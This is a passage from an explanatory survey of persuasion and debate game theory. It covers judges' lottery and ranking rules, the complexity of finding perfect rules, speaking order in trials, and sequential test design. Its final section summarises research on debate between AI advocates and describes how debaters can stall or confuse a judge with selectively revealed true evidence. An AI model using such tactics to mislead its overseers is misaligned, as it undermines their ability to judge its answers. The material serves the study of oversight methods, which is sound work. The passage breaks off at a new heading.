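Each set of four cases that an economist can put together counts as one argument. The economist with 32 cases therefore has 35,960 arguments and the one with 8 has 70, a ratio of about 514 to 1.

The politician can detect this difference by asking for something irrelevant. Heckett and Conitzer suggest that she could be more impressed by countries with seven letters in their names. Suppose she picks a feature that one set in 5,000 has by chance. The stronger economist has about seven such sets on average and almost always has at least one, while the weaker has one only 1.4 percent of the time. If she rules for whichever economist shows such a set, and tosses a coin when both or neither do, she is wrong about 0.7 percent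 of the time. The feature has nothing to do with wages, but it favors the stronger economist because that economist has 514 times as many sets to choose from.

### The highlighting rule

Heckett and Conitzer do much better with a more elaborate lottery. There are about 65 million ways to choose four periods out of 200. Before the debate, the politician goes through all these sets twice, once for each economist, and highlights each set with a probability of about 0.0045. For every pair of one set highlighted for the first economist and one highlighted for the second, she tosses a coin to decide who wins if the economists submit those two sets. She publishes the highlighted sets and the coin toss results, and the economists then submit their sets at the same time.

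If both submit highlighted sets, the published coin toss decides. If only one does, he wins. If neither does, each wins with probability ½.

The stronger economist has about 162 highlighted sets on average. The weaker has none 73 percent of the time, and then the stronger wins with any of his. Another 23 percent of the time, the weaker has exactly one. Each of the stronger economist's sets beats it with probability ½, so the chance that all 162 fail is 1 in 2¹⁶². In general, if the stronger economist has *x* highlighted sets and the weaker has *y*, then

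chance that no single set beats everything the weaker side has = (1 − 2⁻ʸ)ˣ.

With 162 sets against five, this is still only 0.6 percent, and fewer than one debate in 50,000 gives the weaker economist five or more.

Heckett and Conitzer's general bound limits the error rate to 0.000035, or about one mistake in 29,000 debates. The bound is loose, since averaging the formula above over the possible numbers of highlighted sets gives about two mistakes in ten million debates.

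These figures are averages over all possible outcomes of the highlighting and the coin tosses. At least one outcome must be as good as the average, so a fixed rule with an error this low exists.

### When the economists don't know each other's cases

The highlighting rule works because the stronger economist can see what his opponent has and choose a set that beats all of it. The weaker economist has at least one highlighted set in 27 percent of debates, and he would win about half of those if the stronger economist had to guess what he has.

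For this situation Heckett and Conitzer use a simpler rule. The judge puts all the arguments of both sides into one random order, publishes it, and finds for whoever presents the higher-ranked argument. Each advocate's best move is to present his own highest-ranked argument, whatever the other side has. The wrong side wins only if the highest-ranked argument available to anyone is one of its own, so on average

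error = wrong side's arguments / (wrong side's arguments + right side's arguments).

In the minimum-wage example, this is 70 / 36,030, or 0.19 percent. Most of the judge's accuracy comes from asking for several cases at once, because the number of possible sets then grows much faster for the economist who has more cases.

| Cases requested from each economist | Sets available to the stronger side | Sets available to the weaker side | Error of the ranking rule |
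|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 20 percent |
| 2 | 496 | 28 | 5.3 percent |
| 3 | 4,960 | 56 | 1.1 percent |
| 4 | 35,960 | 70 | 0.19 percent |

### How the error falls as the ratio grows

Suppose the right side always has at least *m* arguments and the wrong side never has more than *n*, and let *r* = *m*/*n*. If the advocates don't know each other's options, the ranking rule guarantees an error of at most 1/(*r* + 1), so making *r* ten times larger cuts this bound to roughly a tenth. If they do know each other's options, Heckett and Conitzer prove that, as *r* grows, the error of the best highlighting rule eventually drops below 1/*r*², 1/*r*¹⁰ and every other fixed power of 1/*r*.

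The paper's simplest formula for the second bound gives about 4 percent at a ratio of 514, which is worse than the ranking rule. It becomes better than the ranking rule only as the ratio approaches a million. The figure of 0.000035 comes from a longer formula tuned to the example.

No rule could bring the private-information error down as quickly in every game. Suppose there are 100 possible arguments, the right side has all of them, and the wrong side has a random ten. The wrong side can work out which argument it would present if it also had all 100, then present that argument if it has it and nothing otherwise. It will have the argument one time in ten, and the right side can't tell when this happens. The two sides are then evenly matched, so the wrong side wins at least half of these cases, averaged over which advocate is right. The error is therefore at least 5 percent under any rule,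 or *n*/2*m* in general. The ranking rule guarantees an error of at most 9.1 percent here, which is within a factor of two of the best possible.

This trick fails if the right side can see which ten arguments it faces, because it can then choose a reply to all ten. But knowing the other side's options does not prevent errors when the two sides are closely matched. Heckett and Conitzer show that if the wrong side has 80 of the 100 arguments, every rule has an error of at least 30 percent, even when both sides know everything.

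### When extra arguments make things worse

The judge benefits when the right side gets more arguments, provided the advocates know each other's options. Heckett and Conitzer show by counterexample that this can fail when the advocates have private information.

More evidence for the right side can make a judge less accurate. In one example, there are three possible arguments, called rock, paper and scissors. The wrong side has one of them at random, and the right side has only the one that beats it. If the judge applies the rules of the children's game, the right side always wins. If the right side instead has all three arguments, it can no longer infer the opponent's argument from its own. It has to guess which one to present, and no rule the judge uses can bring the error rate below one in six.

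Their second surprise is that a judge may gain by tossing a coin in a debate. She never gains by doing so when she must choose between two verdicts on her own, since one verdict is always at least as good as the other. Suppose that 90 percent of cases follow the original version above, where each side has one argument. In another 6 percent, both sides have rock, paper and scissors, and the wrong side also has a fourth argument. In the remaining 4 percent, the right side has only the fourth argument and the wrong side has the other three.

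If the fourth argument always wins, the judge is wrong in all of the 6 percent. If it always loses, she is wrong in all of the 4 percent and in half of the 6 percent, where the two sides can only guess, as in rock, paper, scissors. She does better by tossing a coin whenever the fourth argument appears against one of the others. Compared with letting it always lose, this adds no errors in the 6 percent, because the wrong side could already win half of those cases by guessing, and it halves her errors in the 4 percent. Her total error is 5 percent, while Heckett and Conitzer prove that no rule without coin tosses gets below 5.6 percent. In a similar game, a rule that leads the advocates to randomise has an error of 5 percent, and any rule that gives them no reason to randomise has an error of at least 10 percent.

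Glazer and Rubinstein showed that a judge who hears one advocate and chooses between two verdicts gains nothing from tossing coins. *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion* (Sher, 2011) finds that this result depends on the listener's payoff being a concave function of the speaker's, which is always true with two verdicts. Ben-Porath and colleagues extend the result to several advocates, but they assume that advocates can report all their evidence and that their information is independent. The economists' debate meets neither assumption, because each economist may show only four cases and a case that supports one can't support the other.

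### Deciding whether a perfect rule exists

A computer can calculate the error of a given rule in a reasonable time, but finding the best rule is much harder. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether any rule has an error of zero is NP-complete, both in general debate games where the advocates know each other's options and in distinguishing games with or without that knowledge. A fast method for deciding this would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

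One of these is the satisfiability problem. The problem is to decide whether a list of variables can each be set to true or false so that every clause on another list is satisfied. A clause might be "A is true or B is false". Heckett and Conitzer turn any such problem into a debate. Each of the first advocate's arguments gives a variable a value, such as "A is true". Each of the second advocate's arguments cites a clause and a variable in it.

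Each variable has a state in which the first advocate should win. In that state, he has both values of the variable, and his opponent can cite the variable in any clause. Under a perfect rule, one of the two values must win against all those citations, so the rule assigns a value to every variable.

For each clause there is a state in which the second advocate should win. In that state he can cite any variable in the clause, and his opponent can cite the values of those variables that don't satisfy the clause. The second advocate needs a citation that beats all of those values. He can't use a variable whose chosen value fails the clause, because his opponent can cite that value, and the rule lets it win. So under a perfect rule, every clause contains a variable whose chosen value satisfies it, which means the chosen values solve the puzzle. Conversely, any solution to the puzzle gives a perfect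 rule.

The judge's problem is hard even with only one advocate. Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, study a judge who hears one advocate and wants to be right as often as possible. She can get at least half of the best achievable success rate by ignoring the evidence and always giving whichever verdict is right more often. Guaranteeing any fixed improvement on that half is NP-hard, but the problem becomes easy if the advocate can prove any true statement about the state. Hardness results like this concern the worst cases, and the highlighting and ranking rules are easy to generate whenever one side has far more arguments.

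### Does the judge need to know the odds?

In the formal model, the judge knows every possible state and its probability, but the proofs don't require all of this. Heckett and Conitzer fix a state, show that the error for that state is low when averaged over the random rules, and use the probabilities only at the end. A judge who draws her rule at random after the facts are settled therefore gets the same average accuracy whatever the probabilities are. With the ranking rule, she doesn't need to know how many arguments each side has, but with highlighting, she needs a rough idea of the weaker side's number to avoid highlighting too many or too few sets. She shouldn't reuse a rule if someone who has seen it can choose the next question.

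The judge needs a lopsided split to be accurate. If the 40 cases were divided 24 to 16, the ranking rule's error would be 15 percent instead of 0.19 percent. At 21 to 19, it would be 39 percent, not much better than tossing a coin.

### Commitment and the size of the rule

The judge also has to announce her rule and keep to it. Keeping to it is easier in the minimum-wage example, because when the economists play well, the winner under the highlighting rule is almost certainly the one with more cases. The politician therefore has little reason to change her mind afterwards. But she must announce the rule first, because otherwise each economist might pick four of his cases at random. Any two sets of four would then be equally likely whichever side was stronger, and she would be right half the time. This is also an equilibrium, since nobody could gain by acting differently.

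Announcing the rule is a practical problem because a full table for the economists would have about 65 million rows and 65 million columns. Heckett and Conitzer leave open how to describe such rules briefly and whether advocates could respond well to a short description.

UIC's *Lecture 20* (2025), a set of course notes, explains a partial answer from computer science, Goldwasser and Sipser's protocol for proving that a set is large. A verifier picks a random target number and a random hash function, which is a short formula that assigns a number to every possible item. The prover must then present an item whose number matches the target, with proof that it belongs to the set. The prover can probably do this if the set is large, but probably can't if it is small. The hash function only has to be random enough that the numbers it gives to any two items are independent of each other.

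The politician could use such a formula instead of the seven-letter rule. If about one set in 1,600 matched the target, even this weak kind of randomness would guarantee an error below 5 percent. The stronger economist would need a computer to search his 35,960 sets for a match, but the politician would still check only eight cases.

### Letting the economists make claims

The politician could avoid the lottery if the economists could also make claims they don't prove. *Adversarial Selection* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026) studies how two opposed parties who know a population can pick a representative sample from it for someone who doesn't. In the simplest version, one party shortlists half of the items and the other chooses one from the shortlist. Each picks what it likes best, so the result is the median.

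Suppose the politician has a list of the 40 wage increases but doesn't know their effects. One economist names 20 that he says support him, his opponent picks one of them, and the politician checks it to decide who is right. If the first economist has 32 supporting cases, he can name 20 of them, and the one she checks will support him. If he has only 8, at least 12 of the 20 he names don't support him, and his opponent picks one of those. She is right every time after checking one case instead of eight. The rule is simple, requires no probabilities, and still works if the split is 21 to 19.

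This is Lipman and Seppi's claim and refutation again. It requires an opponent who can spot a false item on the shortlist, as two experts on the same 40 cases can. Heckett and Conitzer's ranking rule doesn't require either advocate to know the other's evidence, or every fact to favour one side or the other. It is more useful where the advocates' evidence comes from different sources.

### Does having more arguments mean being right?

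The politician is more than 99.99 percent accurate at judging which economist has more cases. That accuracy doesn't extend to whether raising the minimum wage would help productivity, because 32 badly chosen cases could support the wrong answer.

A judge who goes by how much evidence each side shows can be misled about how much each side has. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, give an example in which a fifth of all observations are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants a high estimate and shows only 9s, and the other shows only 4s. If both show the same number of observations, a judge who averages them gets 6.5. Cao and Sun propose assigning each display slot to a particular observation before anybody knows its value, and leaving the slot empty if the advocate withholds that observation. The first advocate then fills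 a fifth of his slots and the second fills four fifths of hers, which brings the average back to 5. Cao and Sun assume the judge makes no allowance for selection. They support the milder claim that people are not sceptical enough by citing *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on evidence chosen from a larger pool.

An advocate may also be able to manufacture arguments. If the economist with 8 cases could divide each into four, for instance by reporting regions separately, he would have 32, and the judge could no longer use the ranking rule to tell him from his opponent. Cao and Sun avoid this in their setting by registering the studies in advance and forbidding anyone to split or replace them.

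When only one party is informed, a wide choice of options can be a reason to distrust that party. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026), a proposer picks one of the available policies, and a responder who may be unable to evaluate it accepts or rejects it. In the paper's example, there are eight policies, and the responder can evaluate the proposal one time in four. The proposer offers a policy that is good for both sides 84 percent of the time, yet a responder who can't evaluate it accepts only 17 percent of the time, because she fears that he has picked what suits him at her expense. With three or fewer policies, she would trust him. The extra options in this model are policies the proposer might want, whereas the economists' extra options are true cases in their favour. A judge who knows only that an advocate had many options can't tell which kind they were.

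## Is it better to speak first or last?

Common-law courts have the prosecution speak first, and lawyers usually defend this order by saying that nobody should have to answer an accusation before hearing it. In Italian criminal trials, the defendant may ask to go first. As chairmen of the committee that sets American interest rates, Alan Greenspan chose to speak first and Ben Bernanke spoke last.

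Most advice about speaking order concerns the weaknesses of listeners, who may interpret everything in light of the first speech or remember the last one best. D'Agostino and Seidmann ask whether order would still matter if the judge forgot nothing and reasoned correctly. It can, because the second speaker sees the first speaker's evidence before choosing what to show.

### Comparing two orders

It is hard to compare speaking first with speaking last because each game usually has several equilibria. In the motive-and-opportunity case, the prosecution wins 30 percent of the time in the accurate equilibrium and 50 percent in the inaccurate one, and both equilibria exist whichever side speaks first. The defence would therefore prefer to speak last if it expected the accurate equilibrium when the prosecution speaks first and the inaccurate one when the defence does, and would prefer to speak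 first if it expected the reverse.

D'Agostino and Seidmann compare the two orders without guessing which equilibrium people will play. In their definition, a player prefers one order to the other if every outcome under the first is at least as good for that player as every outcome under the second, and at least one is better than some outcome under the second. The player makes this comparison before learning the facts. The test is demanding, because nobody prefers either order if the two share two different outcomes, as they do in the suspect's case.

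Their main theorem shows that, with shared evidence and full reports, an advocate never prefers to lead but may prefer to follow. One side's gain is the other's loss, so if one advocate prefers to follow, the other does too. The judge may prefer one order over the other, but only when the advocates prefer to follow.

To prove that nobody prefers to lead, D'Agostino and Seidmann start from any equilibrium and list the cases that the leader wins. They then construct an equilibrium of the game with the order reversed, in which the same advocate, now following, wins all those cases. An advocate's best outcome as follower is therefore at least as good as its best outcome as leader. Applying the same argument to the opponent shows that the advocate's worst outcome is also at least as good when it follows, so leading can't pass the test.

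### The recording that nobody plays

D'Agostino and Seidmann give their second example in symbols, but it could describe a theft from an office. A guard can prove that the suspect was in the building, and a banker can prove that the suspect was in debt. If the suspect is the thief, there is also a recording of him stealing. Both advocates have access to all the evidence that exists.

| State | Prior probability | Right verdict | Evidence available to both advocates |
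|---|---|---|---|
| In the building, not in debt | 0.1 | Acquit | Guard |
| In the building and in debt, but innocent | 0.3 | Acquit | Guard and banker |
| In debt, not in the building | 0.3 | Acquit | Banker |
| Thief | 0.3 | Convict | Guard, banker and recording |

The standard of proof is 0.6. No evidence can prove the suspect innocent, since the thief was also in the building and in debt.

Suppose the prosecution speaks first and tries to convict the thief with the guard alone. If the judge hears only the guard in that case and in the case where the suspect was merely in the building, the probability of guilt is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, and she convicts. But the thief's lawyer could reply by calling the banker, so the plan works only if the judge would also convict after hearing both witnesses. The prosecution could then also open with the guard against the innocent man who was in the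 building and in debt, and his lawyer would have no reply that would prevent a conviction. If the prosecution opens with the guard in all three cases where she is available, the probability of guilt falls to 0.3 / 0.7, or 43 percent, and the judge can't keep convicting. The prosecution therefore has to play the recording when it exists, and every verdict is right.

If the defence speaks first, the accurate equilibrium still exists, but so does another in which the thief's lawyer calls only the guard and the prosecution calls her again. The same happens when the suspect was in the building but had no debts, because there is nobody else to call. The judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.75 and convicts both men. An innocent man who was in the building and in debt goes free, because his lawyer calls both witnesses.

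The thief's lawyer could also call both witnesses, to make his client look like that innocent man, but the prosecution would then play the recording. The lawyer loses either way, so he has no reason to change his strategy. The prosecution never plays the recording in this equilibrium, but because it could, it wins convictions in 40 percent of cases instead of 30. The defendants in the extra 10 percent are innocent men who were in the building.

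The defence and the prosecution therefore both prefer to speak last, and the judge wants the defence to do so. In a mirror image of the example, where the decisive evidence proves innocence, a guilty man may go free if the prosecution speaks first, so the judge wants the defence to speak first. So a defendant with shared evidence has no reason to object to the common-law order, but that order isn't always the best one for an accurate verdict.

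D'Agostino and Seidmann suggest that a similar threat may explain a tactic in the 2012 American presidential debates. Barack Obama waited until his closing remarks to raise Mitt Romney's leaked comment about the 47 percent of voters who pay no income tax. Romney had presumably prepared a defence, and by speaking last Obama avoided having to show that he could counter it.

The follower's advantage in the theft case depends on the leader having only one turn. If the advocates alternate until one of them passes, a prosecutor who leads can open with the guard and save the recording for later. The wrongful conviction is then possible under both orders, so nobody prefers either order. In an earlier version of the work (2017), D'Agostino and Seidmann say that allowing speeches would also remove any preference, because the judge can ignore them and the two orders would then share more than one outcome.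 This is partly because their test is so demanding that it can show no preference even if one order leads to wrong verdicts far more often in practice.

### When the advocates hold different evidence

A prosecutor can't force a defendant to testify, and in any trial one side may have a useful document that the other can't describe well enough to request. When the two sides have unequal evidence, an advocate may prefer to speak first. D'Agostino and Seidmann give three reasons why, each with an example.

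The burden of proof can favour the side that bears it. Suppose the prosecutor has one witness if the defendant is guilty and a different one if he is innocent, while the defence has the same witness in both cases. If the prosecutor leads, he has to call a witness, and the judge can tell from his choice which case she is in. If the defence leads with its own witness, the prosecutor can stay silent in both cases, and a judge who can't tell them apart may acquit a guilty man. Calling the witness he has when the defendant is guilty wouldn't help the prosecutor, because in D'Agostino and Seidmann's example that witness is also available in a third case, where the defendant is innocent, and the judge assumes she is in that one.

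An advocate may also speak first to stop the other side from proving that it had a piece of evidence. Suppose the defence always has a copy of a certain letter, but the prosecution has one only if the defendant is guilty. If the prosecution produces the letter first, the judge learns that it had a copy and convicts. If the defence produces it first, the prosecution can only point to the same letter, which it could do even without a copy of its own. The judge learns nothing from this and acquits if guilt wasn't already likely enough to convict.

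The remaining reason is more surprising because it concerns an advocate who doesn't know what evidence the other side has. The legal scholar Mirjan Damaska wrote in 1973 that any benefit of going first "pales to insignificance" beside the disadvantage of arguing before the prosecution's case has developed. D'Agostino and Seidmann answer with a version of the motive-and-opportunity case in which each side sees only its own witnesses. Suppose the probabilities are now 0.5 for motive only, 0.1 for opportunity only and 0.4 for both, and the standard is 0.5. A guilty defendant can call both witnesses, but the prosecution can call only one of them, the motive witness 60 percent of the time and the opportunity witness 40 percent.

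| Case | Probability | Verdict if the defence leads | Verdict if the prosecution leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive only | 0.50 | Acquit | Acquit |
| Opportunity only | 0.10 | Acquit | Convict |
| Guilty, prosecution has the motive witness | 0.24 | Acquit | Acquit |
| Guilty, prosecution has the opportunity witness | 0.16 | Convict | Convict |

If the prosecution calls the opportunity witness first, a guilty defendant's lawyer calls nobody, because the motive witness would complete the proof. An innocent defendant who had only an opportunity has no other witness to call. The judge can't distinguish the two cases, so he puts the probability of guilt at 0.16 / 0.26, or 62 percent, and convicts both defendants.

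If the defence leads, a guilty defendant's lawyer calls the motive witness and hopes that she is the one the prosecution has. When he is wrong, the prosecution calls the opportunity witness and wins. The opportunity witness now appears alone only when the suspect is innocent, so the judge then acquits. Leading instead of following reduces the defence's losses from 26 to 16 percent of cases and the judge's error from 34 to 24 percent. Each order has only one outcome here, so the comparison is unambiguous.

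### Leading as a commitment

Speaking second is a problem for the defence because its best reply in one case hurts it in another. When the prosecution has the opportunity witness against a guilty man, his lawyer's silence doesn't save him, and it makes an innocent man's silence look suspicious.

The defence could avoid this if it could publicly commit to its replies before learning which witnesses it had. It might commit that when the prosecution calls the opportunity witness, the defence will recall her if she is its only witness, and otherwise call nobody. A recall would then show that the man is innocent. The guilty man would lose anyway, so the defence loses nothing by committing in advance. But once in court, a guilty man's lawyer would want to recall the witness too, so without commitment the judge can't trust a recall.

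D'Agostino and Seidmann show that in all three of their examples, an advocate who speaks first gets the same outcomes as one who speaks second but commits to its replies. The defence can therefore get the same verdicts by speaking first, without announcing its replies in advance. A guilty man's lawyer who speaks first has to choose a witness before knowing what the prosecution has, so he can't adjust his choice to make his client look like the innocent man.

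This doesn't hold in general. In another of their examples, the prosecution would gain by committing to its replies but gains nothing by speaking first. They also note that each of the three reasons for speaking first can work in the opposite direction, so unequal evidence doesn't support a general rule about who should want to go first. The judge's preferences also become harder to predict. In one example, neither advocate prefers an order, but the judge does, because every verdict is right under one order, while the other has one equilibrium with a wrongful conviction and another with a wrongful acquittal.

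Making the two sides share their evidence doesn't always help the judge. In the burden-of-proof example, a prosecutor who speaks first has to call different witnesses against the guilty and the innocent. If discovery also gives him the defence's witness, he can call that witness first in both cases, which makes a wrongful acquittal possible.

### Choosing the order after seeing the evidence

D'Agostino and Seidmann compare a defendant who always follows with one who can decide whether to lead once he knows the evidence. When the evidence is shared, they find that the defendant never prefers having this choice and may be worse off with it, even though it would seem to be an advantage.

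If the defendant in the theft case can choose the order, the judge may expect every defendant to speak first and take a request to speak second as a sign of guilt. Since no evidence can prove innocence, she can then convict anyone who makes that request, whatever he shows. Every defendant therefore speaks first, and the wrongful conviction that was impossible when the prosecution had to speak first becomes possible again. In general, any outcome that can occur under either fixed order can also occur when the defendant chooses.

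Letting the defendant choose whether to speak first or last can cause mistakes that neither fixed order allows. In one example, every verdict is right under either fixed order. But when the defendant chooses, there is an equilibrium in which one type of innocent defendant speaks first and all other defendants speak last. The judge acquits those who speak first and convicts the rest, including a second type of innocent defendant. If a defendant of this second type spoke first, the prosecution would show all the evidence and the judge would still convict him. The defence would rather always speak first than have this choice, a possibility that the 2020 version of the work had ruled out.

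The judge never prefers to let the defendant choose, although she may learn something about the evidence from his choice. Italian courts may have other reasons for letting defendants choose.

### When each side may call only one witness

The argument for speaking last also depends on full reports. In the original motive-and-opportunity case, with one witness per side, the judge can hear both witnesses against a guilty man only if the defence speaks first. She is then either always right or, in the inaccurate equilibrium, wrong in 20 percent of cases.

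D'Agostino and Seidmann conclude that both advocates now prefer to lead, because the inaccurate equilibrium exists under both orders and the accurate one exists only when the defence leads. But they seem to have missed an equilibrium in which the prosecution leads and calls the motive witness against guilty men. The judge then puts the probability of guilt at 0.375 and acquits. She also acquits when she hears the opportunity witness alone, because in this equilibrium she does so only when the defendant is innocent. The prosecution can't gain by switching witnesses, so every guilty man is acquitted.

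With this equilibrium included, the defence wins 50 or 70 percent of cases if it speaks first and 50 or 100 percent if it speaks last, so neither advocate prefers an order. The judge prefers the defence to speak first, because her error is then 0 or 20 percent, compared with 20 or 30 percent if the prosecution does. This could not happen with full reports, where the theorem implies that she can prefer an order only when the advocates do.

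Glazer and Rubinstein's debate about five cities, in which each side also makes one argument, doesn't favour the follower either. Under their three-mistake rule, the leader wins in 17 of the 32 equally likely states.

### When the advocates design tests

In the games so far, the evidence already exists and the advocates choose what to show. In *Sequential persuasion* (Li and Norman, 2021), the advocates know no more than the judge and take turns designing tests, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor did on his own. Each advocate sees the earlier tests and can add any test, but can't remove one. The judge sees all the results. Li and Norman's example is the lawsuit over Harvard's treatment of Asian-American applicants, in which each side's economist analysed the same admissions data with a different statistical model and responded to the other's reports.

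Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, acting alone, won 60 convictions per 100 defendants by flagging the 30 who were guilty and 30 of the innocent, which left the judge just willing to convict. If the defence can reply, it can design a test that identifies one of the guilty and reveals nothing about the other 59 people flagged. Of these, 29 are guilty and 30 are innocent, so the judge acquits them all and convicts only the one identified. The prosecutor does better with a perfect test, which yields 30 convictions.

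The defence also chooses a perfect test if it goes first. If it designed no test, the prosecutor would use his original one and get 60 convictions. Any other imperfect test would leave some group with both guilty and innocent people in it, which the prosecutor could exploit in the same way. Either order leads to 30 convictions, and every verdict is correct.

Wu (2021), in *Sequential Bayesian Persuasion*, proves more generally that with two senders whose payoffs add up to a constant, full revelation is always an equilibrium. As *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) explains, this holds whatever the order, because any sender can reveal the whole truth alone and so guarantee itself the resulting payoff. The innocent man in the theft case has no such guarantee, because he was in the building and can show nothing that would clear him.

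Order can matter again when a designer can test only some of the facts. *Order of Commitments in Bayesian Persuasion with Partial-informed Senders* (2022) finds that order matters in this setting when the senders' interests conflict and the second sender can make a credible threat. The prosecution's unused recording is a threat of this kind.

The order of speaking can also matter when interests only partly conflict. In one of Li and Norman's examples, two experts advise a decision maker who starts out 80 percent sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Acting alone, the first expert would design a test that left her either 50 or 100 percent sure, and the second would design one that left her either 67 or 100 percent sure.

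If the second expert has the last word, the first chooses a test that leaves the decision maker with a belief of 67 or 100 percent, because he knows the second will add nothing. If the first expert has the last word, he will test further whenever her belief is 67 percent. To avoid this, the second expert reveals the whole truth at the start. Both experts are better off when the first one leads, since he could have revealed everything then and chose not to. The decision maker would want him to go last. Leading again works as a commitment, this time not to add more information.

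### Adding information or obscuring it

In all these models, the follower can add to what the leader has shown but can't take anything away. *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2024) compares this kind of debate with a toxic one, in which the follower can only obscure the leader's information, for example with scandalous or entertaining remarks, or with attacks meant to show that an opponent isn't worth listening to. An accuser and a respondent compete for the support of citizens, who differ in how much it takes to convince them. In the toxic debate, citizens see only the follower's blurred version of the leader's message.

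When the parties' interests are exactly opposed, constructive debate reveals the truth and toxic debate reveals nothing, whoever speaks first and whatever the citizens believed beforehand. In the prosecutor's case, a judge with no information puts guilt at 30 percent and acquits everybody, which is the best result for the defence. Under toxic debate, if the prosecutor leads with a perfect test, the defence blurs the result completely. If the defence leads, it reveals nothing, and the prosecutor has nothing to blur. Either way, the judge convicts nobody and gets 30 percent of the verdicts wrong. If the judge had initially thought guilt more likely than not, the prosecutor would have won every case in the same way.

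Some results extend to parties whose interests aren't exactly opposed. Suppose a minority party gains more from additional support than the majority party loses, which Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk associate with democracies. Toxic debate then still reveals nothing. If instead a majority party gains more by squashing the opposition than the opposition loses, as they suggest happens under authoritarian rule, constructive debate still reveals everything, given some further assumptions about the parties' and citizens' preferences. They suggest this may be why authoritarian governments are so keen to silence their critics, though the model doesn't include a government and is only loosely linked to real regimes.

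The toxic version also gives the follower a lot of power. But a real audience usually hears the accusation before the insult that answers it, and may remember both. In a debate with hard evidence, the follower can't make the judge forget a document she has already seen. For a judge deciding what to allow, preventing such interference matters more than choosing who goes first, at least when the advocates' interests are opposed.

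### Taking turns or speaking at once

Two conclusions about order hold both for fixed evidence and for tests. If the advocates' interests are opposed and each can prove the truth alone, neither gains from a particular place in the order. And an advocate has no reason to give up the last word for a debate in which both sides speak at once. D'Agostino and Seidmann find this with shared evidence, and Li and Norman find it for tests whenever one debate clearly reveals more than the other, as is always the case with two states. (They consider only equilibria in which nobody randomises.)

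Which order is best for the judge depends much more on the model. D'Agostino and Seidmann find that, with shared evidence and full reports, she never prefers the advocates to speak at the same time, and in the five-city debate a reply cut her mistakes from five to three. Li and Norman find nearly the opposite for tests, where taking turns never reveals more than speaking at the same time, provided that nobody randomises and each sender can make its test's results depend in any way on the results of the others' tests.

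Hu and Sobel (2018), in *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, reach a similar conclusion about senders who decide which facts to disclose. Full disclosure is possible when senders act at the same time but generally not when they take turns. If everyone else is about to reveal a fact, no sender can keep it secret, so each may as well reveal it too. But Hu and Sobel doubt that senders would do this when it is against all their interests. When they repeatedly rule out strategies that are never better and sometimes worse than another, the equilibrium that remains is typically the one the senders like best. A judge who asks everyone to speak at the same time may therefore not get full disclosure.

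Extra turns also matter less to designers of tests than to advocates with fixed evidence. Li and Norman show that only each sender's last turn affects which beliefs the judge can end up with, although an extra turn at the start can still influence which of those beliefs she reaches. A sender who can put any amount of information into one test doesn't need to spread it over several. Li and Norman infer that rounds of rebuttal in real courts and debates must exist for some other reason, such as private information or a limit on how much a single argument can convey.

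## What happens when the judge can take in only part of the evidence?

The best rules for short debates, like the one about five cities, need a judge who can work out what each choice of argument implies about the arguments left out. A busy judge may instead believe the few items she has time to read, without asking why the advocates picked them. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study debates with this kind of judge.

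### Feature debates

In a *feature debate*, the world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The true answer to the question is also a number between 0 and 1, and it depends on some of these features. For a yes-or-no question, the true answer is 1 or 0.

Two advocates who know every feature each give an answer, and then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed *N*. The judge starts from the correct prior probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule, as if the revealed features were a random selection. An advocate scores more if its answer is close to the judge's final estimate and its opponent's answer is far from it. The advocates choose which answer to defend, but their interests are opposed once they have given different answers.

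The features are verifiable. If an advocate misstates one, its opponent can point this out, and the judge has time to check one feature per debate and penalise the liar. Kovařík and Carey therefore assume that nobody lies.

The *debate error* is the distance between the true answer and the winning answer. It is zero if the true answer depends on at most *N* features, because either advocate can then reveal all of them alone. If the answer depends on even one more feature, zero error is no longer guaranteed.

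Suppose a bridge is safe only if all four of its joints are sound, and each advocate can reveal three features. Each joint has a one in ten chance of being sound, but on this bridge all four are. One advocate reveals three sound joints, and the other reveals features irrelevant to safety. The judge still gives the fourth joint a one in ten chance of being sound, so she thinks the bridge is probably unsafe. Both advocates can foresee this, so their best answer for the probability that the bridge is safe is 0.1. The true answer is 1, so the debate error is 0.9. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a longer argument than the other.

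### Confusing the judge and stalling

On some questions, the last piece of evidence can still reverse the judge's answer. Suppose four switches control a lamp, which is on if an odd number of them are up. Each switch is up only 1 percent of the time, but today all four are up, so the lamp is off. As the judge learns that one switch after another is up, her probability that the lamp is on goes from 4 percent to 97, then 2, then 99, and finally 0. She is confident at every stage, but each new switch reverses her answer.

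If each advocate can reveal only one feature, the last speaker wins. The judge ends at 97 percent for "on" if the advocate arguing for it speaks last, and at 4 percent if the other one does. Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the speaking order changes the result a lot, this is a warning sign that the debate is probably far from the truth. Any answer between the two results is equally good for the advocates, so the largest possible error is at least half the gap, or about 47 percentage points here.

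An advocate can also stall. Suppose the bridge once had a serious crack that engineers later repaired. Cracks and repairs are both so rare that the judge wasn't considering either. When one advocate reveals the crack, her estimate that the bridge is safe drops sharply, and the other has to use a turn to reveal the repair. Nobody has said anything false, and the judge ends up where she started, but the honest side has one turn fewer for the joints. If proving the repair takes three documents, the accuser uses one turn and the honest side uses three. An advocate with enough of these distractions can keep stalling until the judge runs out of patience.

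Debates do better when some features matter much less than others. In another version, each argument reveals only one more binary digit of a feature's value, like learning which city a person lives in but not the address. Kovařík and Carey assume that the first feature can change the answer by at most half of some amount *L*, the second by at most a quarter, the third by an eighth, and so on. By revealing the most important digits first, either advocate can keep the error below *L*/2^*k*, where *k* is √*N* rounded down. With nine turns each, the error is below *L*/8, even though most of the world remains unknown.

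### When arguments add up

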